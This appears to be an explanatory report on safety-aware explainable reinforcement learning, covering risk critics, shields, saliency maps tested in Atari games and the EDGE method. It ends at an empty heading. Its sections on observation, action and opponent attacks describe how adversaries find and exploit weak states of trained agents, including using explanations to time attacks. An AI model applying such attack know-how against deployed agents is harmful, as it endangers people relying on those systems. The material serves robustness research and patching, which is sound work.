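# Safety-aware explainable reinforcement learning: finding and patching weaknesses in trained agents

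## Reinforcement learning agents, explanations, attacks and patches

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a numerical score. Over many attempts, it comes to favour actions that lead to higher total scores. Programs trained this way have beaten champions at Go, and engineers now apply the method to driving, robotics and medical treatment. In most current systems, a neural network makes the decisions, and nobody can tell why it chose a particular action by reading its thousands or millions of parameters.

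Safety-aware explainable reinforcement learning tries to address that opacity and the problem that an agent with a good average record can still fail badly in a few situations. Researchers explain how a trained agent behaves, use the explanation to find the situations where it fails, and correct its behavior there. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method and states the hypothesis behind it, that safety is a product of explainability.

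### A robot crossing a room

A wheeled robot has to cross a room from one door to another. The state is the situation at one moment, here the robot's position. The actions are single steps: ahead, back, left or right. After each action, the environment returns a reward of −1, plus 100 if the robot reaches the far door. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the robot's action in each state. An episode is one run, which here starts at the first door and ends when the robot reaches the far door or collides with something.

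The direct route takes 10 steps and passes through a narrow gap between two tables, while the detour takes 20 steps. The wheels slip in the gap in 2 episodes out of 100, and the robot then hits a table on its fifth step. A clean run through the gap earns 100 − 10 = 90 and a crash earns −5, so the direct route averages 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × (−5) = 88.1. The detour always earns 80.

These averages are values of the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. At the starting door, Q(start, ahead) is 88.1 and Q(start, left), the first step of the detour, is 80. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard recursion:

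Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The equation adds the reward now to the value V of each state s′ that might come next, weighted by its probability P. The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, the 100 points at the end of a ten-step run are worth about 91 at the start. The robot example uses γ = 1 to keep the sums simple. Some algorithms learn Q and take the action with the highest value, while others adjust the policy directly. With either approach, a well-trained robot in this room goes through the gap.

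### Why safety needs its own number

An engineer who sees only the average score will prefer the robot that crashes, because it scores 88.1 and the other scores 80. Doubling the slip rate to 4 in 100 lowers that average only to 86.2. Test runs can also miss the problem, since at the original slip rate fifty runs in a row pass without a crash 36% of the time. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues more generally that standard testing detects rare catastrophic failures very inefficiently and can create a false sense of safety.

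The same pattern appears in trained agents. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross a small grid beside lava, where slippery tiles push it sideways with probability 0.1. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. Without any safety mechanism, it settled at a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

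*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that penalties can encourage safe behaviour but rarely guarantee it. In the robot's room, subtracting 100 points for a collision lowers the direct route's score to 86.1, but the robot still takes that route. It takes the detour only if the penalty exceeds 405, and a designer would need to know the slip rate beforehand to calculate that threshold.

The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps a separate signal for safety, the cost. A collision might carry a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. The agent then has to

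maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ β

where r is reward, c is cost, E is the average over episodes and β is a safety budget. With β = 0.01, always taking the gap is out of bounds whatever it earns, since its expected cost is 0.02.

The constraint also has a weakness, because it limits only the average cost. A robot that tosses a coin at the starting door to decide whether to take the direct route has an expected cost of exactly 0.01, which satisfies the budget, and an average reward of 84.05, which is higher than the detour's. It still hits a table once in a hundred runs. Some researchers therefore replace the expected cost with a measure of the worst outcomes, such as conditional value at risk, which *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions as an option.

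The Q-function Q_task(s, a) estimates future reward after an action, and a second Q-function, Q_risk(s, a), estimates future cost. Researchers call the networks that learn them the task critic and the risk critic. For the robot at the starting door, Q_risk(start, ahead) is 0.02. Shefin and colleagues describe their tasks as CMDPs but don't include a cost budget in the agent's objective. Their agent maximises reward, and they use the recorded costs to train the risk critic.

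### Local and global explanations

A local explanation gives the reason an agent took one action at one moment, such as why a robot turned left. A global explanation summarises how the agent behaves across many states.

One local explanation is a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the input that most affect the network's output, though tests in Atari games have cast doubt on the conclusions people draw from such maps. Another is reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into components so an engineer can see how much of the robot's preference for the gap comes from saving steps. Global explanations include selected video clips of the agent in a few situations, typically ones where its choice greatly affects later reward. They also include policy graphs, which group similar states into nodes and draw the agent's actions as arrows between them, with the probability of each transition.

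Many methods try to find the moments that matter in an episode, often called "critical", but the word has two meanings. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) uses it for states where the choice of action has a large effect on the episode's accumulated reward. A time step of that kind is a decisive step in this report. Shefin and colleagues define a safety-critical state as one where the agent's chosen action has an estimated risk above a set threshold. A method that finds decisive steps may therefore miss dangerous ones. For example, a fork where one branch is a long dead end is decisive but safe. Halfway through the gap, where the danger is highest, going on and backing out may carry the same chance of a slip, so the choice hardly matters.

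An explanation must also be true of the agent, a property called fidelity. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual test, which is to disturb whatever the explanation marks as important and measure how far performance drops. A larger drop counts as higher fidelity. Shefin and colleagues, who also want explanations to be readable and to work at both levels, instead count how often their graph predicts the agent's actual action. An engineer who trusts a low-fidelity explanation will patch the wrong place.

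### Attacks and the access they need

If ordinary testing is too slow to find rare failures, an adversary, usually another program, can search for them instead. Attacks differ in what the adversary can manipulate.

An observation attack alters what the agent sees, not the environment itself. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most published attacks target the state, which includes the agent's observations, and relatively few target its actions or rewards. The attacker must be able to alter the sensor data and know which small change will do harm. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights, computes how the output responds to each input value, and shifts the input in the harmful direction. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and watch outputs, the stricter setting that *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) describes.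 *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found, in experiments with Atari games, that a disturbance designed against one policy also interfered with others trained for the same task, so an attacker without the weights can train a substitute policy and develop the attack on that.

An action attack leaves the agent's observations unaltered but replaces its chosen action before it takes effect. The attacker needs control of the command channel and some way to choose a harmful replacement. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) trains a second agent to choose the replacements. This adversarial policy requires a working copy or surrogate of the attacked agent and its environment, but no knowledge of the attacked agent's internals.

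The effect of an attack depends heavily on its timing. A forced sideways step on open floor loses the robot a point or two, but the same step inside the gap puts it into a table. A list of safety-critical states is therefore very useful to this kind of attacker, which means that an explanation of the agent can also guide an attack on it. But a forced crash is weak evidence of a mistake in the policy, because any robot pushed sideways in the gap would hit the table, however well it had learned to steer. The attack does show where the agent leaves itself no margin and whether it recovers after a push.

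In an opponent attack, the adversary controls another agent in the victim's environment but does not tamper with the victim's sensors or commands. In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker could sample the victim's actions without limit but could not see its weights. In one test game, *You Shall Not Pass*, a simulated humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker won 86%. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Training such an adversary took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims.

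Gleave and colleagues assume that the victim's policy stays frozen and note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining introduces no new faults. Freezing also gives the attacker a fixed policy to attack.

### How a shield works

A shield is a runtime check that blocks or replaces actions it scores as too risky. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two positions for it. A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions from the available options before the agent chooses. A post-posed shield checks the action after the agent chooses it, so it works on an agent whose policy is already fixed and requires no information about the shield.

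In the post-posed case the agent observes state s and proposes action a, and the check computes a risk for the pair. If the risk is at or below a threshold δ, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise a fallback rule supplies a substitute. Pranger and Könighofer write this as

shield(s, a) = a if risk(s, a) ≤ δ, and f(s, a) otherwise

and suggest several choices for f: a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. Suppose the robot's shield uses Q_risk with δ = 0.01. The robot proposes "ahead" at the starting door, the check returns 0.02, and the shield substitutes "left". With δ = 0.05 the robot goes through the gap as before. A low threshold has a drawback too, since a policy that keeps steering back towards the gap will trigger the shield again and again, and the robot may stay safe without ever arriving.

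The meaning of "risk" also varies. Pranger and Könighofer compute the chance of a violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. By that measure, one step ahead from the door is harmless because the robot could still turn back. Q_risk measures the risk if the agent instead follows its own policy afterwards, and this robot won't turn back. A shield based on the first measure therefore intervenes later, at the entrance to the gap.

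The risk figures can come from a formal model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank whose inlet adds up to 2 litres a second and, once open, must stay open for three seconds. To prevent overflow, their shield forbids opening the inlet above 93 litres. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and Pranger and Könighofer say their current tool is limited to small state spaces. A learned risk critic can handle larger and continuous state spaces, but without the guarantee. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out that an inaccurate shield can block good actions; by the same reasoning, it can allow bad ones.

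Position matters under attack as well. A shield can catch a forced action only if it sits between the attacker and the motors.

### Four kinds of patch

A patch corrects an agent's behaviour in particular situations. The simplest kind is a lookup table of actions that override the agent's own. The designers of EDGE, an explanation method from 2021, took episodes the agent had lost, tried random actions at the decisive steps, and stored the actions that turned a loss into a win. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, the agent checks the table as it runs and follows its original policy when it finds no match. The results depend heavily on how much random exploration the designers can do and on the size of the table.

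A shield with a second policy handles more situations. When the shield's check is triggered, this safety policy, trained only to avoid costs, picks the substitute action. Shefin and colleagues patch their agents this way.

Restricting the observation hides the input that misleads the agent. Gleave and colleagues tried this on the runner as a diagnostic test, replacing the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The modified runner won 99% of its episodes against the adversary, but lost 78% against an ordinary blocker, compared with 47% for the original runner. This drop in performance is a good reason to hide inputs only at chosen moments rather than permanently.

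Fine-tuning changes the policy itself by training it further. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against its adversary, the adversary's win rate fell to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this loss, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of the time, up from just under half before fine-tuning. In both cases, rerunning the attack produced a new adversary that won at least as often as the first. The new adversaries had to trip the runner physically, so fine-tuning had removed the original weakness but left another.

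Papers in this field often describe patches as working "without retraining". This usually means that the original policy's weights stay fixed, but other components may still need a good deal of training.

| Patch | Original weights | Work still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Fixed | Trial runs to find overrides that help |
| Shield with safety policy | Fixed | Training the safety policy and any learned risk critic; setting the threshold |
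| Restricted observation | Fixed | A rule for what to hide, and when |
| Fine-tuning | Changed | Further training, and checks that old skills survive |

xSRL leaves the original policy unchanged and adds three trained components: the risk critic, the safety policy and the adversarial policy used for the attack. Leaving the original unchanged still has an advantage, because whatever engineers validated about its choices continues to hold wherever the patch does not intervene.

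### Explain, attack, patch, explain again

Shefin and colleagues combine these steps into a cycle. They explain the trained agent, attack it at the states the explanation marks as risky, patch it, and then explain the patched agent to see what changed and what new weaknesses appeared. Other methods cover only part of the cycle, but the same questions apply to them.

- Did the explanation locate anything? The fair comparison is an attack with the same number of interventions at randomly chosen moments. If that does as much damage, the explanation added little.
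- What did the attacker have access to, and could anyone outside the laboratory get it?
- Which component made the agent safer? A shield that checks Q_risk at every step would work just as well if nobody ever looked at the explanation. Fewer collisions after a patch are evidence for the shield and the safety policy, and they become evidence for the explanation only when a patch designed without it does worse.
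- How much task success did the safety cost, counting the episodes in which the agent avoids every obstacle and never reaches the door?
- Did anyone train a new attack against the patched agent, or only repeat the old one?

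## Saliency maps tested in Atari games

Researchers explaining deep reinforcement learning agents mostly began with Atari 2600 games. The agent receives the picture on the screen, usually the last four frames, and responds with a joystick movement. Saliency maps suit this setting because the heat map lies directly over the game, and anyone who has played Breakout can form an opinion about what the agent is doing. Atari games can show whether a map correctly identifies what the agent's choices depend on, which an engineer has to know before patching anything. They can't show whether a map makes an agent safer, because they award points and record no separate safety cost.

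### Three ways to draw a map

The simplest method takes a derivative. Let s be the screen, written as a long list of pixel values, and Q(s, a) the network's estimate of future reward for action a. Close to one particular screen s₀, the network behaves almost like a straight-line function:

Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

Each entry of w is the rate at which Q changes with one pixel, and the map colours the pixel by that rate. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives this formula. For an agent that outputs action probabilities instead of Q-values, researchers differentiate the raw scores that are converted into those probabilities. The result is called a gradient map or a Jacobian map.

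Because gradient saliency maps of game-playing agents were generally poor, Greydanus and colleagues perturbed the screen instead in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). They blurred a small patch, ran the network again, measured how much its output changed, and repeated this for patches all over the screen. Their agents had one output that chose the action and another that estimated future reward, so they drew a blue map for the first and a red map for the second.

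Object saliency works with things instead of pixels. Iyer and colleagues slide a small template picture of, say, a ghost across the screen to find where it matches. They then paint the ghost over with the background colour, which gives a new screen s_o, and compute

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

Suppose the agent in Ms. Pac-Man rates going right at 50. Painting out a ghost raises the rating to 60, so the ghost's w is −10 and it counts as a bad object. Painting out a cherry instead lowers the rating to 45, so the cherry's w is +5.

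Iyer and colleagues also tested whether people can read such maps. Forty participants watched five-second clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether three frames of object saliency came from the same clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. This suggests people can get some information from the maps, but not much. The test didn't measure whether the explanations people base on the maps are true of the agent.

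### Forty-six claims about agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers were using saliency maps. Of 90 papers that cited the main methods, 11 used the maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. In every claim, the researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence.

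Some other claims would be hard to test. One paper reported that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Nobody has said how the agent's behavior would have differed if it had recognized the diver and shot it anyway. Another paper reported that an agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance" as it nears its target.

Testing a claim takes little work, as the three tested claims show. Researchers suspected from their saliency maps that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They ran the agent several more times and found that it mostly died of suffocation, not collisions. Researchers also suspected from the maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside its usual route. The agent went past without eating it. A Space Invaders agent that tended to shoot from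 the left kept doing so after the researchers inverted the enemy formation, and it failed to clear the ships.

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in one form:

{concept set X} is salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For Breakout, this might become "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, so it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel." An experimenter can measure X on the map and watch for B in play. Nobody can observe R directly, but a claim about R implies what should happen to the map when the game changes.

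### Changing the picture or changing the game

An Atari game keeps a hidden state, such as the position of the ball, the remaining bricks and the score. The game program draws the screen from that state, and the network takes the screen as input. A saliency method alters the drawn screen but not the state. If it blurs the ball, the network receives an image that the game could never have produced. The network's output on such an image may mean very little, because it saw no images like it in training.

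Atrey and colleagues distinguish interventions by what they change. A distortion changes only pixels. Most saliency methods do this, and so do observation attacks that add invisible noise to an image. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game's state but keeps the concept under study intact. For example, mirroring the whole Breakout screen preserves the tunnel. A "fat-hand" intervention changes the state and also disturbs the concept, for instance by teleporting the agent to a new position.

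Semantics-preserving interventions are the useful kind for testing a claim. If the agent has learned about tunnels, the saliency on a tunnel should be similar whether the tunnel is on the left or the right. Atrey and colleagues ran such tests in Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game state directly. They measured an object's saliency as the average over a box around it, and repeated their tests with gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps.

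### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to open a tunnel at one side and send the ball through it, because the ball then bounces above the wall and removes many bricks by itself. One of the best-known claims in the field is that deep agents learn to do this on purpose, and saliency maps that highlight the tunnel seem to confirm it.

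Atrey and colleagues trained an agent with A2C, a standard algorithm, and chose a frame in which the tunnel was bright on the saliency map. They mirrored the brick pattern alone, then mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. They also slid the bricks sideways by various distances, once with the ball and paddle in their original positions and once with both moved to the far left. If the tunnel caused the brightness, the bright area should have moved with it.

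Saliency on the tunnel depended heavily on the tunnel's location. It weakened when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right, and neither mirrored frame reproduced the original pattern around the new tunnel.

The experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. Its results are consistent with an agent that aims at tunnels on the right-hand side, where it may have dug most of them in training. But the test does show that a general skill at aiming for tunnels can't be inferred from one tunnel highlighted on a saliency map. An engineer who made that inference would have no reason to test the agent with tunnels on the left.

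### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the agent has to cover a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. Its saliency maps repeatedly highlighted the score display, often as strongly as the agent's own figure, although the displayed score has no effect on the game. One explanation is that the agent may use the score to choose its next move, since Amidar is deterministic and a given score always appears at the same point on a familiar route.

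Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. They tested whether the change in reward from normal play correlated with the change in saliency.

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation between changes in reward and object saliency |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 |
| Replaced with a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 |
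| Fixed at one value throughout | 0.04 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered at every step | 0.12 |

All four changes hurt performance to some degree, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course. The paper's text describes all but one of the correlations as statistically insignificant, while its table lists three of the four as significant. This discrepancy makes little difference to the argument, because even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

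The map was partly right here. The agent's early deaths confirm that the score display mattered to it, and an attacker who could write to that corner of the screen would have found a real weakness. But the map did not show which changes would do the most harm, and its brightness barely changed even though the agent was now playing badly.

The other Amidar test checked an impression Atrey and colleagues had formed from the maps, that enemies became brighter as they approached the agent. This would be expected if the agent was tracking danger. Over 1,000 frames, they compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the agent. With object saliency, the relationship was significant for only two of the five enemies, and one of those was brighter when further away. With perturbation saliency, all five were somewhat brighter when closer, with correlations between saliency and distance of −0.19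 to −0.32.

They then deliberately moved enemies nearer and further away. The relationship disappeared for object saliency, and for four of the five enemies under perturbation saliency. Gradient saliency didn't change at all. So nearby enemies were brighter in ordinary play mostly because of something other than their nearness, perhaps the part of the maze where close encounters happen. The agent may still avoid enemies well, but an enemy's brightness isn't a reliable collision warning.

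### What a single frame leaves out

Saliency methods come from image classification, where the task ends once the network labels a picture. Reinforcement learning differs in at least four ways that matter for saliency maps, and the Atari experiments provide evidence on only some of them.

These saliency maps don't show when a reward will arrive. In Breakout, the shot that opens a tunnel leads to points many bounces later. A map of the action scores covers only the present choice, and a map of the Q-value combines all later reward into a single total, so the same bright pixel can reflect a point in the next frame or ten points a minute later. This argument rests on what the formulas compute, and the Amidar score test is consistent with it but wasn't designed to isolate this effect.

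An agent's actions, unlike a classifier's answers, also determine what it sees next. If it turns left in a maze, it sees the left side. Small differences in its choices can therefore build up into a different episode. The score test provides evidence on this point, because the saliency of the display followed almost the same course while the agents took different paths and died at different times.

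Many policies sample their actions from a probability distribution. If the network gives "right" a probability of 0.6 and "left" 0.4, the agent still goes left 40% of the time. A saliency map can explain these probabilities but not which action is sampled. If blurring a patch of the image lowers the probability of "right" from 0.6 to 0.5, the patch looks faint on the map, even though the blur changes one move in ten on average. Atrey and colleagues chose two deterministic games partly to keep the interpretation of the agent's choices stable.

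The saliency value combines reward and risk in one number. The ghost with w = −10 might force a detour that loses 10 points, or it might bring a 1% chance of an ending that loses 1,000, and both would have the same colour on the map. No Atari experiment tests this, since the games have no cost signal. An engineer with a risk critic could replace Q with Q_risk in the object formula to map risk alone. This would separate risk from reward but wouldn't solve the other three problems.

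### Using the maps to find hypotheses

As the title of their paper suggests, Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps a useful exploratory tool for producing hypotheses, which experiments must then test. This worked in the case of the suffocating submarine. Greydanus and colleagues likewise used their maps to debug agents that played badly, looking for the basis of their poor decisions. Researchers have since used saliency to choose which parts of a driving image to alter, and as a baseline for methods that search for decisive steps.

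Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) make the best recent case for the maps in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average the totals over a fixed set of 50 frames, and compare these averages between agents, rather than interpreting single frames. They mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's output backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share.

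In Breakout, they compared ten agents from each of four training algorithms. By the end of training, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN gave about 60% of their saliency to the bricks, against about 20% for A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored about 400, so the score gave no sign of the difference. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and computed

Δr = (r_perturbed − r_unaltered) / r_unaltered

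where r is the average reward over ten episodes. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1, a nearly complete collapse. For A2C and PPO it stayed around 0. As a control they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, with a similar number of pixels, and no agent suffered.

Most of the 46 claims lacked that control. In this test, changing what the map marked hurt performance, changing something else of similar size did not, and the map predicted which agents would fail. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks. However, the map predicted only whether an agent depends on an object's appearance, not what the agent does with the object.

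Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong with a second ball that gave no reward. This ball retained some saliency for the agents, and in 100 controlled trials in which they could reach only one ball, they sometimes went for the useless one. A designer could have spotted this wasted effort from a saliency map. The approach requires labeling the objects beforehand, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that it may obscure relations between objects, such as distances and speeds.

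Another line of work examines whether saliency maps are right when the correct answer is known, which it never is for a neural network. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the console so that gradients can pass through it. Their two versions exactly match a reference emulator in memory and on screen for 64 games. Because the console's wiring is known, anyone can check an explanation of the console against how it actually works.

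Maier and colleagues first show how gradients can mislead. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number. The derivative through that step is zero, so a plain gradient shows no effect of the joystick on the screen. When they replaced the step with a smooth approximation in the gradient calculation, all of the gradient fell on the cannon, with the correct direction. A dark area on a gradient map may therefore hide an influence that passes through a step like this. So far they have explained only the console, and haven't tested any agents or ranked any saliency methods.

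### The paddle that Pong agents followed

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the agent plays against an opponent controlled by the game. Greydanus and colleagues suspected from their maps that a Pong agent had memorised a winning sequence against this opponent, but Atrey and colleagues list this among the claims not tested by an experiment. Several years later, another team used a different kind of explanation and found that an agent depended on the opponent.

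Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions a person can follow from start to finish. They call them SCoBots, for successive concept bottleneck agents. A concept bottleneck is a stage at which the model has to express everything it passes on in named, human-readable quantities. A SCoBot works in three stages:

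1. An object extractor turns the screen into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and other properties.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations between them, such as distance and speed.
3. An action selector picks the move from these numbers. The designers first train a small neural network for this and then copy its behaviour into a decision tree.

In a skiing game, for instance, the tree selected "right" because the horizontal distance to the left flag was above 15 pixels. The SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary deep agents or better across nine games.

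The tree for Pong unexpectedly showed that, at the state Delfosse and colleagues examined, the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so the paddle's height is almost interchangeable with the ball's. The correlation between the two heights was 99.6% over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

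To check this, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent while leaving it in play. The ball was still visible, so a player who watched the ball would hardly have noticed. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play. Yet saliency maps of the deep agents had marked the ball and both paddles, as a human would hope. The maps were right about which objects mattered, but they couldn't show that the agent was using one of them as a stand-in for another.

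The evidence is less direct for the deep agents than for the SCoBots, because no decision tree shows how they choose their actions. Hiding a paddle also gives the network an unfamiliar kind of image, which could itself disrupt its play. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping its movement after it returns the ball. Delfosse and colleagues also cite this test as evidence against the saliency maps.

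The correction was simply to remove the opponent from the list of objects, so the action selector could no longer use it. The resulting agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 for the SCoBot with the full list, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. It learned to win with steep vertical shots that are hard to return.

This patch changes the original policy. The paper never says outright that the corrected agent was trained from scratch, but it reports separate learning curves and training times for the two versions, 5 hours 42 minutes with the shorter list and 7 hours 41 minutes with the full one. A tree that branches on the opponent's position also can't run without that number. Unlike the masked runner of Gleave and colleagues, the SCoBots lost no skill, because they learned to play without the missing information.

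The explanation was useful here because it identified the faulty input, which led directly to the repair. But Pong has only three moving objects, so an engineer could have found the same fault by hiding each in turn. A readable tree should offer a greater advantage in games with more objects, though it also takes more work to read. The method also needs a good object extractor. Delfosse and colleagues took the objects almost directly from the console's memory. When they simulated a poorer extractor, with 5% of objects missed and positions off by a few pixels, a neural-network version of their agents still did about as well in every game except Kangaroo. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) followed up with agents whose object detectors learn without labelled examples.

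### Making the games easier

Hiding the opponent suggested a more general test, changing the game itself, which requires no explanation of the agent. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games, and the collection has since grown to more than 224. Its designers don't have the games' source code, so they overwrite the console's memory while a game is running. To freeze the opponent in Pong, they keep restoring its previous height while the ball is heading for the agent.

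Earlier tests had mostly made games harder, so an agent might have failed only because of the added difficulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, from the same university in Darmstadt, therefore focused on changes that should make a game easier or leave it about as hard. They stopped all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo, and moved the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels.

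Every type of agent did worse on the full set of about 30 variations in 17 games. IMPALA, an algorithm that used a larger network, still played above human level on average but lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games the team examined more closely. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%.

To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online. Each practised one of the 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. People improved in 13 of the games, in most of these by a wide margin. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different, though they still lost less performance than the agents did.

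The contrast is striking but somewhat overstated. The team picked these 15 variations because most agents did badly on them and people were likely to cope, so the results give little evidence of how often a random change would break an agent. People always played the altered version last, after half an hour of practice, so some of their improvement may be ordinary learning.

The tests show that readable inputs don't guarantee robust behaviour. Agents that work from lists of objects hardly reacted to changes of colour, as expected, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in their scores. Blüml and colleagues interpret the failures as shortcuts like the one in Pong. That is plausible, but a falling score doesn't identify its cause. A Freeway agent that fails when the cars stop may have timed its steps by the traffic, or the unfamiliar frames may have disrupted its network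 in some less specific way. Each cause would need a different patch.

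## EDGE: finding the decisive steps of an episode

A saliency map explains a single frame, so it can't show which moves in a lost game of Pong caused the loss. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) works with whole episodes. It learns to predict how an episode ended from the record of what happened in it, then identifies the time steps the prediction relied on as candidates for the decisive steps.

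The main tests of EDGE used three games that give a reward only at the end, for a win or a loss: Pong, *You Shall Not Pass*, and *Kick and Defend*, a penalty shootout between two simulated humanoids. The agent being explained was the runner in *You Shall Not Pass* and the kicker in *Kick and Defend*.

### Predicting the result from the record

EDGE needs only the states, actions and rewards of recorded episodes. It doesn't use the agent's network or its Q-values. For *You Shall Not Pass*, Guo and colleagues recorded 31,900 episodes for training and 2,000 for testing, and padded each to 200 steps. The model has three stages:

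1. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what came before, takes in the state and action at each step t. It outputs a short list of numbers, hₜ, that describes the step. A small extra network turns the last of these lists into a summary e of the whole episode.
2. A Gaussian process turns these descriptions into one number per step, fₜ.
3. A weighted sum of the fₜ predicts the final reward.

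A Gaussian process is a statistical model in which similar inputs get similar outputs. Its kernel function measures the similarity:

k(x, x′) = exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Θ (x − x′))

This is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart, with Θ setting how quickly. EDGE adds two such processes together, which is why Guo and colleagues call it additive. The covariance between two steps, which may come from different episodes, is

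α₁² k₁(h, h′) + α₂² k₂(e, e′)

The first term links similar moments, and the second links episodes that unfolded similarly. The learned weights α₁ and α₂ set the balance between them.

The prediction is then

y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

where y is the final reward and T the number of steps. For a game that ends in a win or a loss, EDGE computes one sum for each outcome and converts the two into probabilities. The weight wₜ is the importance of step t. Guo and colleagues put the weights in the last stage on purpose. In an attention network, a common alternative, the importance scores come first and another network processes the result, so a step with a high score may have little influence on the final prediction.

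An exact calculation requires comparing every recorded step with every other, which is infeasible for six million steps. EDGE therefore summarises the steps with 600 representative points, or 100 in Pong. It trains by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood of the observed results. A penalty on the weights pushes the unimportant ones towards zero.

Because the weights are fixed after training, EDGE gives one list of step numbers for all wins and another for all losses. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts methods of this kind by whether they return time steps, states or actions. EDGE returns time steps, so if step 140 has the largest weight, EDGE marks it even in a game where the ball was at the far end of the table. This can work only if the agent's games unfold in similar ways.

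Guo and colleagues offer two ways to fit the explanation to a single episode. One adds the steps that correlate strongly with those on the list. The other replaces the fixed weights with a small network that computes new ones for each episode, but this version had slightly lower fidelity in their tests. Both versions learn from recorded episodes, and Cheng and colleagues point out that such methods depend on the quality of the recordings and have trouble with states that never appear in them.

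### Steps that reveal a loss and steps that cause it

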